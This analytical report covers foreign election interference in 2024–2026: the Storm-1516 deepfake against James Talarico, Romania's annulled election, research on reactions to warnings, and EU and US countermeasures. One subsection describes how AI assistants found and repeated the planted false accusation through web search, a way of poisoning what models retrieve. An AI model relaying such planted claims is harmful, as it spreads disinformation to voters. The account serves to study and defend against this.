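The most serious known case of the campaign began on 20 October, the day after early voting opened in Texas. An account on X using the name and photograph of a real man posted a video in which he appeared to accuse James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of sexually assaulting him at school in 2012. The accusation was false, but Talarico had taught at the school from 2011 to 2013.

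The man in the photograph really had been one of Talarico's pupils. When Lead Stories telephoned him the next day (*Fact Check*, 2026), he said that he wasn't the person in the video and that Talarico had never abused him. He called the clip "very bad AI" and thought someone had made it with material from his Facebook account. A detection tool put the probability that the videos were AI-generated above 99%. The lips didn't quite match the words, and the body hardly moved.

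The operators seem to have prepared carefully. Shalev (2026), in *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico*, writes that they created the account in September and waited a month before using it. Fifteen bots then shared the video at once, and a right-wing account with 185,000 followers picked it up. Shalev's newsletter is openly partisan, but earlier operations spread their material in a similar way.

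The research company Graphika attributed the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group that specialises in fake whistleblowers. In 2024 the group had spread a similar accusation against Tim Walz, Harris's running mate. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) notes that governments have publicly linked the group to Russian military intelligence. Linvill reached the same conclusion as Graphika from different evidence. In MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), he found that accounts sharing the new material had also shared the group's earlier work. An imitator could copy the style of the videos fairly easily, but would find it harder to get the same accounts to share them. The attribution is strong but not certain, because no payment record or confession has emerged.

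Linvill also linked the group to a video about Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio. It imitated a news broadcast and attributed invented allegations to a former intern of his. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, called the video "fairly low-tech". Both stories used real people's names, which made them seem verifiable but also gave reporters someone to contact.

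More than 850,000 people viewed the Talarico video in its first day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. X then suspended the account, but MPR News reported a week later that copies of the videos were still online, some with hundreds of shares. Meduza cites a count of more than 1.3 million views for one post. Some of these views may have come from bots, given what the other network was doing, and many of the real viewers presumably lived outside Texas.

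Even under generous assumptions, the effect would be hard to detect in the result. If all 850,000 views came from different Texan voters and 2% of them (an invented figure) switched from Talarico to his opponent, those 17,000 voters would move the margin by 34,000 votes. About 8 million people voted in Texas in the previous midterms, so the margin would change by roughly 0.4 percentage points, and polls are routinely wrong by several times that.

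### How AI assistants repeated the claim

The morning after the video appeared, the monitoring company NewsGuard asked several AI assistants whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, as did AI Overview, the summary Google places above its search results. The pages AI Overview cited didn't mention any such accusation.

Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US Foreign Malign Influence Center, analysed the episode for the Council on Foreign Relations. She attributes it to a "data void", in which no reliable source has yet written about a new claim and only the attacker's material can be found. A day-old accusation can't have been in a model's training data, so the assistants presumably found it by searching the web. Attackers therefore don't have to wait for a model to learn planted text, and planting it can work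 even in the last days of a campaign, at least until fact-checkers publish something for the assistants to find.

Brandt doubts that Storm-1516 set out to fool chatbots, and thinks it may simply have benefited when they were fooled. Other Russian operators do seem to target them. Drozdiak describes tests in which the British research company CASM Technology put 3,000 queries to chatbots. In nearly 500 cases, or about one in six, the chatbots cited a propaganda group's falsehoods as legitimate. But the researchers chose the questions, and voters might ask such questions often or almost never.

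Brandt sees the assistants as the latest in a series of cases in which Russia has used an audience and a reputation that someone else had built. In 2016 it used an invented writer to place articles on real alternative news sites. In 2020 it hired freelance journalists who didn't know who their employer was, and in 2024 it secretly funnelled money to right-leaning American influencers.

She argues that an assistant gives a claim "the authority of an answer" and helps it reach far more people than a post could. The added authority is plausible, because people expect an assistant to have looked something up. The wider reach lacks evidence, since nobody has published how many Texans asked about Talarico that day. Only 8% of US adults used a chatbot for information about the election, which suggests that few did. But AI Overview appears in ordinary searches, so some people who read its answer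 would not have counted themselves as chatbot users.

### Assessments after the midterms

Talarico won on 3 November, and Democrats took control of both chambers of Congress. Nine days later, CNA reported in a headline that foreign meddling "did not seem to sway" the elections. That fits the result, but the result alone can't show what effect the video had. The attack may even have helped Talarico. His spokesman quickly told reporters that powerful people were slandering him because they couldn't beat him with the truth, and this may have rallied some voters to him.

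Democrats did better nationally than the polls had predicted, as Open Measures' *After the Vote* notes. This makes it unlikely that Russian videos turned large numbers of voters against them in the last weeks, because the polls would then probably have overestimated their support.

Researchers would also struggle to separate Russia's effect from everyone else's. Dale reports in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate* that the Republicans' Senate campaign committee released a deepfake of Talarico speaking to the camera for more than a minute. Deck's figure of $187 million for AI-generated adverts is spending by American campaigns. If Talarico's support had dropped on 21 October, his opponents' adverts would have been as plausible a cause as Storm-1516.

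Comparing Texans who voted on 19 October, before they could have seen the video, with those who voted later would not isolate its effect. People who vote on the first possible day are usually committed partisans, who would have been harder to sway at any time. Surveys that ask people whether they saw the video have the same problem, because those who follow politics closely enough to see it differ from those who don't.

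Counting the votes changed in a single race may also miss some of what these operations achieve. People familiar with US intelligence told Drozdiak that Russia was trying to discredit members of Congress who support Ukraine, that China was targeting races relevant to its relations with the United States, and that Iran was trying to undermine faith in the electoral system. Russia would gain if a senator in a safe seat said less about Ukraine for fear of another fake video, even if no election was affected.

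Voters may not get an official account for a long time. Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said in October that a classified report had found Russia using AI to undermine trust in individual candidates and in the elections. Both are Democrats, the party Russia was mainly attacking, though they expected it to target Republicans who support Ukraine as well. Officials had already said they would not issue public warnings before the vote. In 2024 they sometimes issued more than one a week, but the administration has since dismantled some of the offices that tracked foreign influence.

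Rumours of fraud spread widely on election day, with no obvious need for foreign help. Open Measures, a company that monitors social media, saw thousands of accounts claim that power cuts and faulty machines were part of a plot against Republican voters. The rumours subsided sharply after Trump told the New York Times that he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. He later shared posts questioning the election's honesty, but these gained little attention beyond people who already believed such claims.

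## Damage to trust in elections when few votes change

The fraud rumours around the US midterms soon subsided, but Romanians are still arguing about their presidential election of November 2024. Romania's own judges cancelled it before the runoff, and much of the anger since then has been directed at them. Nobody has shown how many votes the suspected foreign operation won, so the case seems to support the view that an operation can wreck an election without changing many votes, although here it was the court that stopped the election.

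### How Romania lost an election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round on 24 November with 22.94% of the vote. According to PISM's *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election*, polls had not predicted his win, and he had been almost unknown a few weeks earlier. He campaigned heavily on TikTok and told the electoral authority that he had spent nothing. He was due to face Elena Lasconi, a centre-right mayor, in the runoff on 8 December.

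The European Court of Human Rights describes what happened next in *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025). On 28 November, Romania's defence council announced that there had been cyberattacks intended to influence the election. It also said that TikTok had given one candidate preferential treatment and had not labelled his videos as electoral material. The council didn't name him, but his identity was clear. On 2 December, after a recount, the Constitutional Court confirmed the first-round result. Two days later, President Klaus Iohannis declassified the intelligence behind the council's announcement. On 6 December, after Romanians abroad had begun voting in the runoff, the Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the whole election.

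Charter 97's *Romania's Constitutional Court Annuls Presidential Election Results* (2024) reports that, according to the declassified papers, 25,000 automated TikTok accounts could have been campaigning for Georgescu. The papers also alleged that a man named Bogdan Peșchir had spent about €1 million promoting him on TikTok, according to *Romania* (2024), an analysis by the Warsaw think tank OSW. The papers mentioned a state actor but did not name it.

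The Court's reasons were mostly about campaign rules. According to Dobrescu (2025), in *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President*, the Court found that a candidate's promoters had gained him an unfair advantage by misusing the platforms' algorithms and omitting the labels legally required on electoral adverts. It also found that his declared budget of zero contradicted the intelligence.

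Officials barred Georgescu from the May 2025 rerun. George Simion, leader of the nationalist party AUR, promised to make him prime minister and won 41% in the first round. In November 2024 the two men had together won about 37%. Georgescu's support evidently outlasted his TikTok campaign, although some of Simion's votes may have come from anger at the annulment. Simion lost the runoff to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, by 46.4% to 53.6%. He then asked the Constitutional Court to annul that election too, alleging foreign interference, but the Court refused.

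### What investigators have found since

The evidence of undeclared promotion is stronger than the evidence that Russia directed it. In December 2024 the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. The party said someone had hijacked its campaign. If Snoop's report is right, some of the money that looked foreign came from a Romanian party that opposed him.

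President Dan has said that a 2025 report by the Prosecutor General proves Russian influence. But on 27 November 2026 he told reporters that the election "was not annulled because of Russian influence" (Europa FM, *Nicușor Dan*, 2026). He explained that the Court had referred to a "state or non-state" operator and that its decision did not depend on which it was. Later that day he clarified that Russia had nevertheless tried to manipulate the election (Cistelican, *Nicușor Dan revine și clarifică declarația privind rolul Rusiei la anularea alegerilor*, 2026). Both statements can be true, but a voter who had heard for two years that Russia was the reason for the annulment could easily feel misled.

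Dan promised a full report on the affair during his own campaign. It still hasn't appeared, and its scope has grown. In August 2026 his office said the report would cover two decades of Russian operations (Popescu and Vochin, 2026, *Surpriză de la Nicușor Dan*). Adevărul complains in *Ziua care a despărțit România în tabere total opuse* (2026) that no official account yet explains, with evidence, who intervened, how and on what scale.

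In November 2026 the Romanian party AUR published its own account of the annulment of the 2024 presidential election, a report of more than 400 pages that accuses the Constitutional Court, the secret services and the European Commission (Rachieru 2026, *Ce cuprinde raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024*). Prosecutors have also opened a criminal case about the annulment after receiving 600 complaints (Marin 2026, *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal în legătură cu*).

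In August 2026 Romania's High Court allowed prosecutors to try Georgescu, the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others for alleged actions against the constitutional order (Dumitrescu 2026, *Romania's High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu and mercenary leader*). The alleged plot concerns unrest after the annulment, so even convictions would not show who paid for the TikTok campaign or whether it won votes.

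### Could the campaign have changed the outcome?

Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, who came third. The covert campaign would have had to win Georgescu up to 350,000 votes, about one in six of his total, to put him in the runoff. It could have needed fewer if those voters would otherwise have backed the two candidates just behind him. Winning him one in six of his votes would be a much larger effect than experiments have found for adverts in US presidential elections. But he was new to most voters and had no party label, and persuasion seems to work better in those conditions.

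The contest for second place was far closer. Lasconi beat Ciolacu by fewer than 3,000 votes out of more than 9 million. If the campaign took 3,000 more votes from Ciolacu than from Lasconi, it changed who reached the runoff, even if Georgescu would have come first without it. Nobody can check whether this happened, because nobody knows whom Georgescu's voters would otherwise have chosen.

### For and against the annulment

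A report by the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, offers the annulment's defenders some support (Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts*, 2025). The Commission argues that irregularities need only be serious enough that they may have affected the outcome, because requiring proof that they did would set "too high a hurdle". It treats foreign influence as potentially just as damaging as a candidate's own offences. It also points out that campaign finance rules would lose their force if judges could never cancel an election over them, even in extreme cases.

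The Commission doubts that the content of a candidate's messages could justify annulling an election, but thinks that secret funding could. The Romanian Court therefore didn't need to show that anyone had manipulated voters' minds, and its reasoning about money is stronger than its reasoning about distorted opinion.

The Court's procedure is harder to defend. On its own initiative, it reopened a result it had confirmed four days earlier. The Commission would allow courts to act on their own initiative only in exceptional circumstances and under clear rules. It also expects them to hear the people affected, to identify the violations and evidence precisely, and not to rely solely on classified intelligence. Georgescu complained that he had no chance to refute the accusations. Iohannis had declassified the intelligence papers, but publishing an intelligence summary doesn't test whether it is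 accurate.

Romania's law may also set a higher standard than the one the defenders cite. The Commission lists Romania among the countries that appear to require a court to find that irregularities more likely than not affected the result. Romania's election law has detailed rules for cancelling a presidential election at a competitor's request, but the Court didn't mention them in its judgment.

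Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, told Brussels Signal (2025) that the papers contained "no concrete evidence of Russian interference". Lasconi, who had reached the runoff, called the decision illegal. Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the Constitutional Court, still considers it a black stain on the Court's history (Novacovici and Hera, 2026, *INTERVIU Fost președinte CCR*). Its current president, Simina Tănăsescu, replies in ACTMedia's *Constitutional Court's head* (2026) that the ruling was not an isolated case in Europe. Austria's constitutional court did annul a presidential runoff in 2016, but because officials had mishandled postal votes and leaked early results. A rerun with better officials can fix those problems, but it can't make voters forget a campaign they have already seen.

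No international body has decided whether the annulment was justified. The Venice Commission expressly declined to examine the facts. The European Court of Human Rights rejected Georgescu's case because the right he relied on covers elections to a legislature, not to Romania's presidency. Romania Insider's *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic* claims that the ruling breached most of the Commission's principles, but that is the outlet's own judgement.

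The evidence justified an urgent investigation and probably penalties for undeclared spending. But the published evidence was too weak to justify cancelling millions of votes, especially without giving the winner a hearing. If officials had enforced the labelling rule during the campaign, they might not have had to choose between accepting a tainted result and discarding it.

### How people react to news of interference

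In *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* (2020), the political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks tested how Americans respond when they learn about foreign meddling. They asked participants to imagine a presidential election in which a foreign country took a side. The scenarios varied which party the country helped and how far it went, from a public endorsement to covert operations.

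People condemned the interference more, lost more faith in democracy and were more eager to retaliate when the foreign country helped the other party. Even mild interference, such as an endorsement, divided them along party lines. Few supported a military response, even when their own party was the target. An attacker could therefore set the parties against each other just by being discovered, without provoking the retaliation that an armed attack would bring. The main limitation is that the scenarios were invented and participants were told that a country had interfered, so they didn't have to decide whether to believe it, whereas people in Romania disagreed about whether interference had happened.

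Warnings about disinformation can do damage even when people don't see any disinformation. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch tested this with Americans in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (2024). Alarming accounts of disinformation made people see it as a bigger danger, left them less satisfied with democracy, and increased their support for restricting what people can say online.

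Warnings can also make people doubt things that are true. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), by Emma Hoes and colleagues, tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation in experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three made people less likely to believe both false claims and true ones. In two experiments by John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022), telling people about deepfakes made them more likely to think that real political videos were fake, and didn't help them spot actual fakes.

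In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), a study of 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi also found that an "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline false. Yet such labels don't seem to make policy messages less persuasive. Readers may use a label to judge whether a report is accurate but ignore it when weighing an argument.

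These studies measured answers given shortly after a single warning, so they don't show whether months of warnings would have a larger effect or whether people would stop noticing them.

### Exaggerated power and false denials

If belief in an operation does harm, its operators have a reason to exaggerate its influence. Just before the 2018 US midterms, a website claiming to speak for Russia's Internet Research Agency boasted that the agency's fake accounts were influencing the election. Facebook, which had already been removing such accounts, later cited the episode as an example of "perception hacking", which means making people believe that an operation is more powerful than it is. The method needs very few accounts, because journalists and politicians repeat the boast. The bots that inflated view counts on fake celebrity videos in 2026 could also have made that operation seem more powerful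 whenever a news report quoted the counts.

Opponents of a foreign state can help it by exaggerating its influence. PISM's analysis of the annulment described Georgescu's campaign as "possibly supported by Russia", yet called the case proof of Russia's ability to interfere. Such statements helped Russia if it wanted Romanians to think it could choose their president.

Politicians can also exploit the suspicion by dismissing true stories as fake. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. They showed people real political scandals, in some cases followed by the politician's claim that the story was misinformation. This false claim won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but mostly failed when they had seen it on video. Convincing fake videos have since become much more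 common, so denials may now work against video too.

False claims of foreign interference can be as dangerous as real interference. In South Korea, domestic politicians used such claims in a campaign that ended in an attempted coup, according to International IDEA's *Resisting Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference*. The president declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the election commission. Simion's request to annul the Romanian rerun was a milder example, and the Court's earlier decision made his request seem less far-fetched.

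### Separating foreign causes from domestic ones

Sceptics reply that people distrust elections mainly because of their own politicians. The 2020 US election is good evidence for this. Most Republicans told pollsters afterwards that Joe Biden had not won legitimately, a claim that came from Donald Trump, not from a foreign account. International IDEA also concludes, from case studies of Georgia, South Africa, South Korea and the United States, that foreign operators could not succeed without domestic help. In South Africa's 2024 election, domestic politicians made baseless claims of fraud, while any foreign impact appears to have been rather limited.

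But IDEA also argues that foreign operations can help create the domestic weaknesses they later exploit, by preventing strong institutions from developing. If so, weaknesses that look mainly domestic in any one year could partly result from years of foreign influence. *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence* (Lahmann, Custers and Scott, 2025) finds the research on the harm such campaigns do inconclusive and contested.

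Researchers could better identify why trust falls by surveying the same people repeatedly. In Romania, they would have needed to survey a group before the first round, after the result, after the release of the intelligence on 4 December and after the annulment on 6 December. A fall in trust in the second survey would point to the result as the cause, a fall in the third to the news of interference, and a fall in the fourth to the Court's decision. The last two events were only two days apart, so the survey would have had to be running already to measure trust between them. Adevărul reports that trust in institutions has eroded since then, but a decline over two years could have any of these causes, or different ones.

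Experiments could better isolate the foreign contribution by showing people the same fraud rumour from a domestic politician, a covert foreign account, or both, and then measuring whether they would accept a defeat. Researchers would also need to trace where real voters first heard such rumours. If 95% heard them from domestic politicians who had not picked them up from abroad, removing every foreign account would make little difference. The 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no detectable effect on belief in the election's legitimacy, but it can't settle this question because it tested adverts, mostly from domestic campaigns, not covert posts about fraud.

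### When to warn the public, and what to tell them

A general warning to be suspicious affects everything people read, and most of what they read is true. Suppose someone sees 95 true stories and 5 false ones, and a warning makes them 10 percentage points less likely to believe each false story and 2 points less likely to believe each true one. On average, the warning prevents 0.5 false beliefs (5 × 0.10) and 1.9 true ones (95 × 0.02). These numbers are invented, but *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, 2022) makes the same point with a model. The warning could still be worthwhile if a false story were about where to vote, because someone who believed it could miss their chance to vote.

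Warnings should therefore name the claim, explain what is wrong with it and show the evidence. In October 2020, Iranian operators posing as a far-right group sent threatening emails to American voters and circulated a video suggesting that fraudulent ballots could be cast. US officials named Iran within about a day and told people not to believe the claims. Voters then knew which claims to disregard and had a reason to trust the ballot. The rebuttal of the fake video accusation against James Talarico was similarly specific, because reporters had spoken to the man whose identity the video used.

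After the first round of the election, Romania's defence council hinted at a candidate without naming him and gave the public no evidence to examine. For six days, people could suspect the result but could not check their suspicions. The announcement also came late, since unlabelled videos had been visible during the campaign, when officials could still have dealt with them.

Officials should usually respond publicly to a false claim before the vote if they have solid evidence and the claim is already spreading or could stop people from voting. Publicising an obscure fake may bring it more attention. When officials know that a claim is false but not who made it, they can correct it at once and attribute it later. They should also state how far it has spread and whether it affects the voting system, because "Russia is attacking the election" could mean a hacked vote count or forty social media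 accounts with no followers.

The experiment by Tomz and Weeks suggests that even a precise warning may divide people if it reveals that a foreign state favours one party. Voters will also suspect a government's motives when it announces that a foreign state is helping its opponent. They would have less reason to if the conditions for a warning were agreed before the campaign and the decision were left to officials who don't answer to a candidate. Staying silent is also risky, because if the operation comes to light after the vote, the losers can ask why nobody told them.

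## Laws, platform rules and public bodies that limit foreign persuasion

Governments can do more than warn voters about foreign operations. A covert campaign needs money, data about its audience, accounts to post from, a way to get its posts seen, and a false identity. Laws and platform rules try to block one or more of these, and nearly all such laws and rules also restrict people with no connection to a foreign state.

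| Safeguard | What it blocks | How attackers get round it | Cost to lawful speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU advertising law | Money, audience data, concealment | Local fronts, unpaid posts | Paperwork for small campaigns |
| Platforms refusing political adverts | Money | Paid influencers | Newcomers and charities lose cheap publicity |
| EU duties on large platforms | Accounts, amplification | New accounts, genuine users who share the material | Platforms may bury lawful posts to be safe |
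| US ban on foreign election spending | Money | Groups that hide their donors, adverts about issues | Foreign residents can't pay for campaigning |
| Foreign agent registration | Concealment | Not registering, or hiring people who don't know the real client | Stigma for lawful groups with foreign ties |
| Official warnings | Concealment | Acting too late for a reply | Suspicion of people who hold the same opinion honestly |

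There is little evidence that any of these measures protects an election. Officials can count the adverts that platforms refused and the accounts they removed, but nobody has run an experiment in which a law covered some voters and not others.

### Europe's rules on political adverts

The European Union's Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers messages, normally paid for, that come from a party or politician or that aim to influence a vote or a law. Each advert must carry a label naming its sponsor and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor. A linked notice must give the cost and state whether the money came from outside the EU. The regulation doesn't restrict the content of adverts. It exempts journalism that no outsider has paid for and opinions that people express in a personal capacity.

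In the three months before a vote, companies may sell political adverts about it only to sponsors who declare that they are EU citizens, permanent residents with the right to vote in that election, or EU organisations that aren't under foreign control. The timing is sensible, because the gains that Kalla and Broockman found from early campaigning had faded when researchers checked again. But the rule relies on sponsors telling the truth. Although sellers must make reasonable efforts to keep accurate records, they have to demand a correction only when a declaration is "manifestly erroneous". A foreign agency could probably get around the rule by recruiting a local citizen with a plausible company.

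Lying about who is buying an advert helps less against the limits on targeting, because a platform can enforce them by removing the banned options from its order form for every customer. A platform may use personal data to choose who sees a political advert only if it collected the data from that person and they explicitly agreed to this particular use. It may not profile people using sensitive data, such as their race, religion or political opinions, even with their consent.

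If the Internet Research Agency had been unable to target readers by their interests, it would have had to pay to show its 2016 boycott advert to many people it didn't want to reach, including some who would have publicly objected. Limits on such targeting probably do less against ordinary persuasion, since removing list-targeted adverts from Facebook feeds in 2020 had no detectable effect on votes.

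In the last month of a campaign, most companies must answer regulators' questions within 48 hours. Researchers, journalists, election observers and rival parties can also request an advert's records, but companies have up to a month to reply. A journalist who notices a suspicious advert three weeks before an election might not get an answer until after the vote. A public database would remove much of that delay. The European Commission adopted technical rules for one in April 2026 and is still building it.

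The maximum fine is 6% of a company's annual income or worldwide turnover. For Meta, which took in about $165 billion in 2024, that would be almost $10 billion. A front group with a budget of €200,000 would face at most €12,000, which wouldn't deter an intelligence agency. The fines therefore put pressure mainly on the companies that sell adverts.

### Google and Meta withdraw

The two largest sellers of political adverts responded to the new rules by ending those sales in the EU. Google announced its decision in November 2024 and Meta in July 2025, and both had stopped by early October 2025. Both blamed the rules' complexity and legal uncertainty. Meta also stopped selling adverts about social issues, which charities had used to campaign.

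The withdrawal blocks far more than the regulation requires. Neither a Russian front nor a new Portuguese party can now openly buy a political advert on Facebook in Europe. Established parties still have members, press coverage and large followings to fall back on. *Political Advertising Online and Offline* (Fowler et al., 2021) found that a much broader range of US candidates advertised on Facebook than on television, particularly in races for lower offices. If Europe is similar, the withdrawal hurts little-known candidates most.

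A ban on political adverts is also easy to get round. TikTok had banned them since 2019, but undeclared paid promotion still appeared there before Romania's annulled election. An influencer paid to praise a candidate looks like any other supporter. The regulation treats such praise as political advertising, but a platform that didn't sell the advert has no invoice to show investigators. Europe may therefore have replaced adverts that left a record with promotion that often leaves none. That looks harmful on balance, because adverts seem to have little effect on how people vote in national elections.

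### Accounts and amplification

Covert operations rely mostly on unpaid posts, as the Internet Research Agency did in 2016. The main EU law on such posts is the Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess how their services could harm elections and public debate, and reduce those risks. According to Mondaq's *Transparency of political advertising rules now in force*, they must also assess the risks from their political advertising services.

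A platform can meet these duties without judging whether a post is true. It can remove a group of accounts that one operator secretly controls, or stop its software from promoting a video whose views come from bots. Such measures would have been appropriate for the fake celebrity clips of 2026.

Enforcement has been slow. The Commission opened an investigation into TikTok's handling of election risks in December 2024, eleven days after the Romanian annulment. A year later it issued its first fine under the act, €120 million against X for misleading blue ticks, an inadequate database of adverts, and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. These are all failures of transparency, so the Commission could prove them without deciding which political posts were harmful.

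Bans on fake accounts don't reliably keep their operators out. The deceptive networks that Appel and colleagues studied reached tens of millions of Facebook users around the 2020 US election, although Facebook already prohibited such networks. They might have reached more people without the ban, but nobody knows how many more.

The act's wording puts lawful speech at risk, because almost any angry post could have a "negative effect" on public debate. A company facing a fine of up to 6% of its turnover has an incentive to suppress too much. The act requires platforms to give reasons when they remove or restrict someone's post, and to let that person appeal. But if a platform changes its ranking software for everyone, thousands of users may lose readers without being told.

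In November 2025 the Commission presented the European Democracy Shield, a plan to coordinate these efforts. It includes a network of fact-checkers, a procedure for handling large incidents under the Digital Services Act, and a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, where member states can share warnings. Taking part in the centre is voluntary, so the plan's success depends on how much governments are willing to tell each other. The plan is not a law and gives nobody a new power to remove posts.

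### Foreign money and foreign agents in the United States

US law bars foreign nationals, except permanent residents, from spending money to influence any federal, state or local election. A federal court upheld the ban in 2011 in *Bluman v. FEC*, and the Supreme Court affirmed the decision the next year. The ban stopped one of the challengers, a Canadian lawyer living legally in New York, from printing flyers supporting Barack Obama and openly handing them out in Central Park.

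The court also interpreted the ban as stopping foreigners from paying for messages that tell people how to vote, but not for messages about political issues. Many of Russia's adverts in 2016 were about race or policing and didn't mention a candidate, so the ban would not have covered them.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?*, illegal foreign money for campaigns typically passes through super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums for independent campaigning, and "dark money" groups, which don't name their donors. Requiring dark money groups to name large donors would let voters and journalists check whether those donors are foreign, making the ban on foreign money easier to enforce. It would also expose citizens who have good reasons for giving anonymously.

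The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people to disclose political or publicity work they do in the United States at the request or direction of a foreign government. Unless exempt, they must register with the Justice Department and label the material they distribute. In September 2024 prosecutors charged two employees of the Russian broadcaster RT with secretly sending almost $10 million to a Tennessee company that paid right-leaning influencers. The law helped to shut the operation down soon afterwards, but by then most of the money had been spent and the company had published nearly 2,000 videos. The accused were out of reach in Russia, and the influencers said they hadn't known who was paying them.

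Protection of audience data is weaker. A 2024 law bans data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to Russia, China, Iran or North Korea, but it doesn't cover information already public. In July 2026 President Trump told the nation that China had tried to influence the 2020 election. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the Chinese actions he described involved obtaining voter rolls legally.

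American courts would probably reject some of the European rules. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The decision protected the right of Americans to receive the material, regardless of the foreign sender's rights. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court held that a statement doesn't lose constitutional protection just because it is false. Congress therefore can't simply ban foreign propaganda or political lies.

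Even disclosure rules can fail in court. After the Russian adverts of 2016, Maryland required websites to publish who had bought political adverts from them and to let the state inspect their records. Google stopped accepting such adverts in Maryland, much as it later did in Europe. Several newspapers sued, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that the state couldn't apply the law to them. The judges didn't decide whether it could apply to social media companies, so a narrower law might survive.

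### The federal retreat since 2025

The second Trump administration has closed or cut most of the offices that tracked foreign influence. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. She also told prosecutors to bring criminal charges against people who failed to register as foreign agents only when their conduct resembled traditional espionage. In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed his department's office for countering foreign disinformation. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced she was winding down the Foreign Malign Influence Center.

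Bondi wanted to free resources for more urgent work and to "end risks of further weaponization and abuses of prosecutorial discretion". Rubio accused his department's office of helping to silence Americans. Gabbard called the centre redundant and said the previous administration had used it to justify censorship.

The complaint about censorship has some basis. Before the 2020 election, the FBI warned social media companies that foreign hackers might leak stolen material. When the New York Post published emails from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter, Twitter briefly blocked links to the story and Facebook limited its spread. The laptop was genuine, and the FBI had held it since 2019. The FBI's vague warning had made the companies suspicious of the story, so no official needed to order them to suppress it.

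But the Supreme Court threw out the main lawsuit over officials' contacts with platforms in 2024, because the people suing couldn't show that officials had caused the platforms to restrict their posts. The administration could also have chosen a narrower remedy, such as requiring officials to publish what they told the platforms. Closing the offices also left election officials, who have no power to take posts down, with less help.

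The cuts extended to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which mainly protects voting systems but had also warned local officials about foreign threats. Swenson (2026) reports in *US cybersecurity agency releases election infrastructure plan 40 days before midterms* that the agency lost about 1,000 employees and that the administration cut $10 million from two cybersecurity programmes, one of which served state and local election officials. CBS News reports in *Trump zeroes in on election security* that the government as a whole lost thousands of workers with election-security duties.

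On 14 October, shortly before the midterms, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry was weakening. Ryan Macias, an election security expert who has advised the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, said the agency had been "literally nonexistent" from 2025 until mid-September 2026, when most of the preparation should have been over (Raw Story, *Officials fear cybersecurity agency meant to protect US elections compromised by Trump*, 2026). By 1 November, the channels for telling election officials about foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016, according to a CNN report quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026).

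The administration did act late in the campaign. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Hegseth orders cyber, intelligence agencies to prioritize election defense* that in September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told military cyber and intelligence agencies to prioritize defending the election. The same month, CISA published an election security plan about five weeks late. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin promised to carry it out in full, but Swenson found that election officials had already paid private companies for help. Johnson (2026) reported in *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates* that some states had also begun building their own defence networks.

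Congress fared better than the states. In October, Warner and Himes said their access to intelligence had improved under the new intelligence chief, Jay Clayton (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*). Better access helps lawmakers oversee the agencies, but it does little to help a county clerk respond to a fake video.

Two incidents give a rough idea of what voters lost. In October 2024 a video appeared to show someone destroying ballots for Trump in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. Local officials declared it fake the same day, and federal agencies blamed Russia the next day. In 2026 a fact-checker exposed the video about James Talarico within about a day, but private researchers had to work out who was behind it. Voters could still learn that the video was fake, but they had weaker evidence that a foreign state had made it, because these researchers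 couldn't intercept Russian messages or trace secret payments.

### Who decides to warn

Other democracies have kept or strengthened their warning systems, but they disagree about who should run them.

| Country | Who decides to warn the public | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| France | The government, using findings from VIGINUM | An operation must meet four legal conditions |
| Sweden | The Psychological Defence Agency | Harmful foreign influence, with no set level of seriousness |
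| Canada | Five senior civil servants, during election campaigns | A threat to the country's ability to hold a free and fair election |

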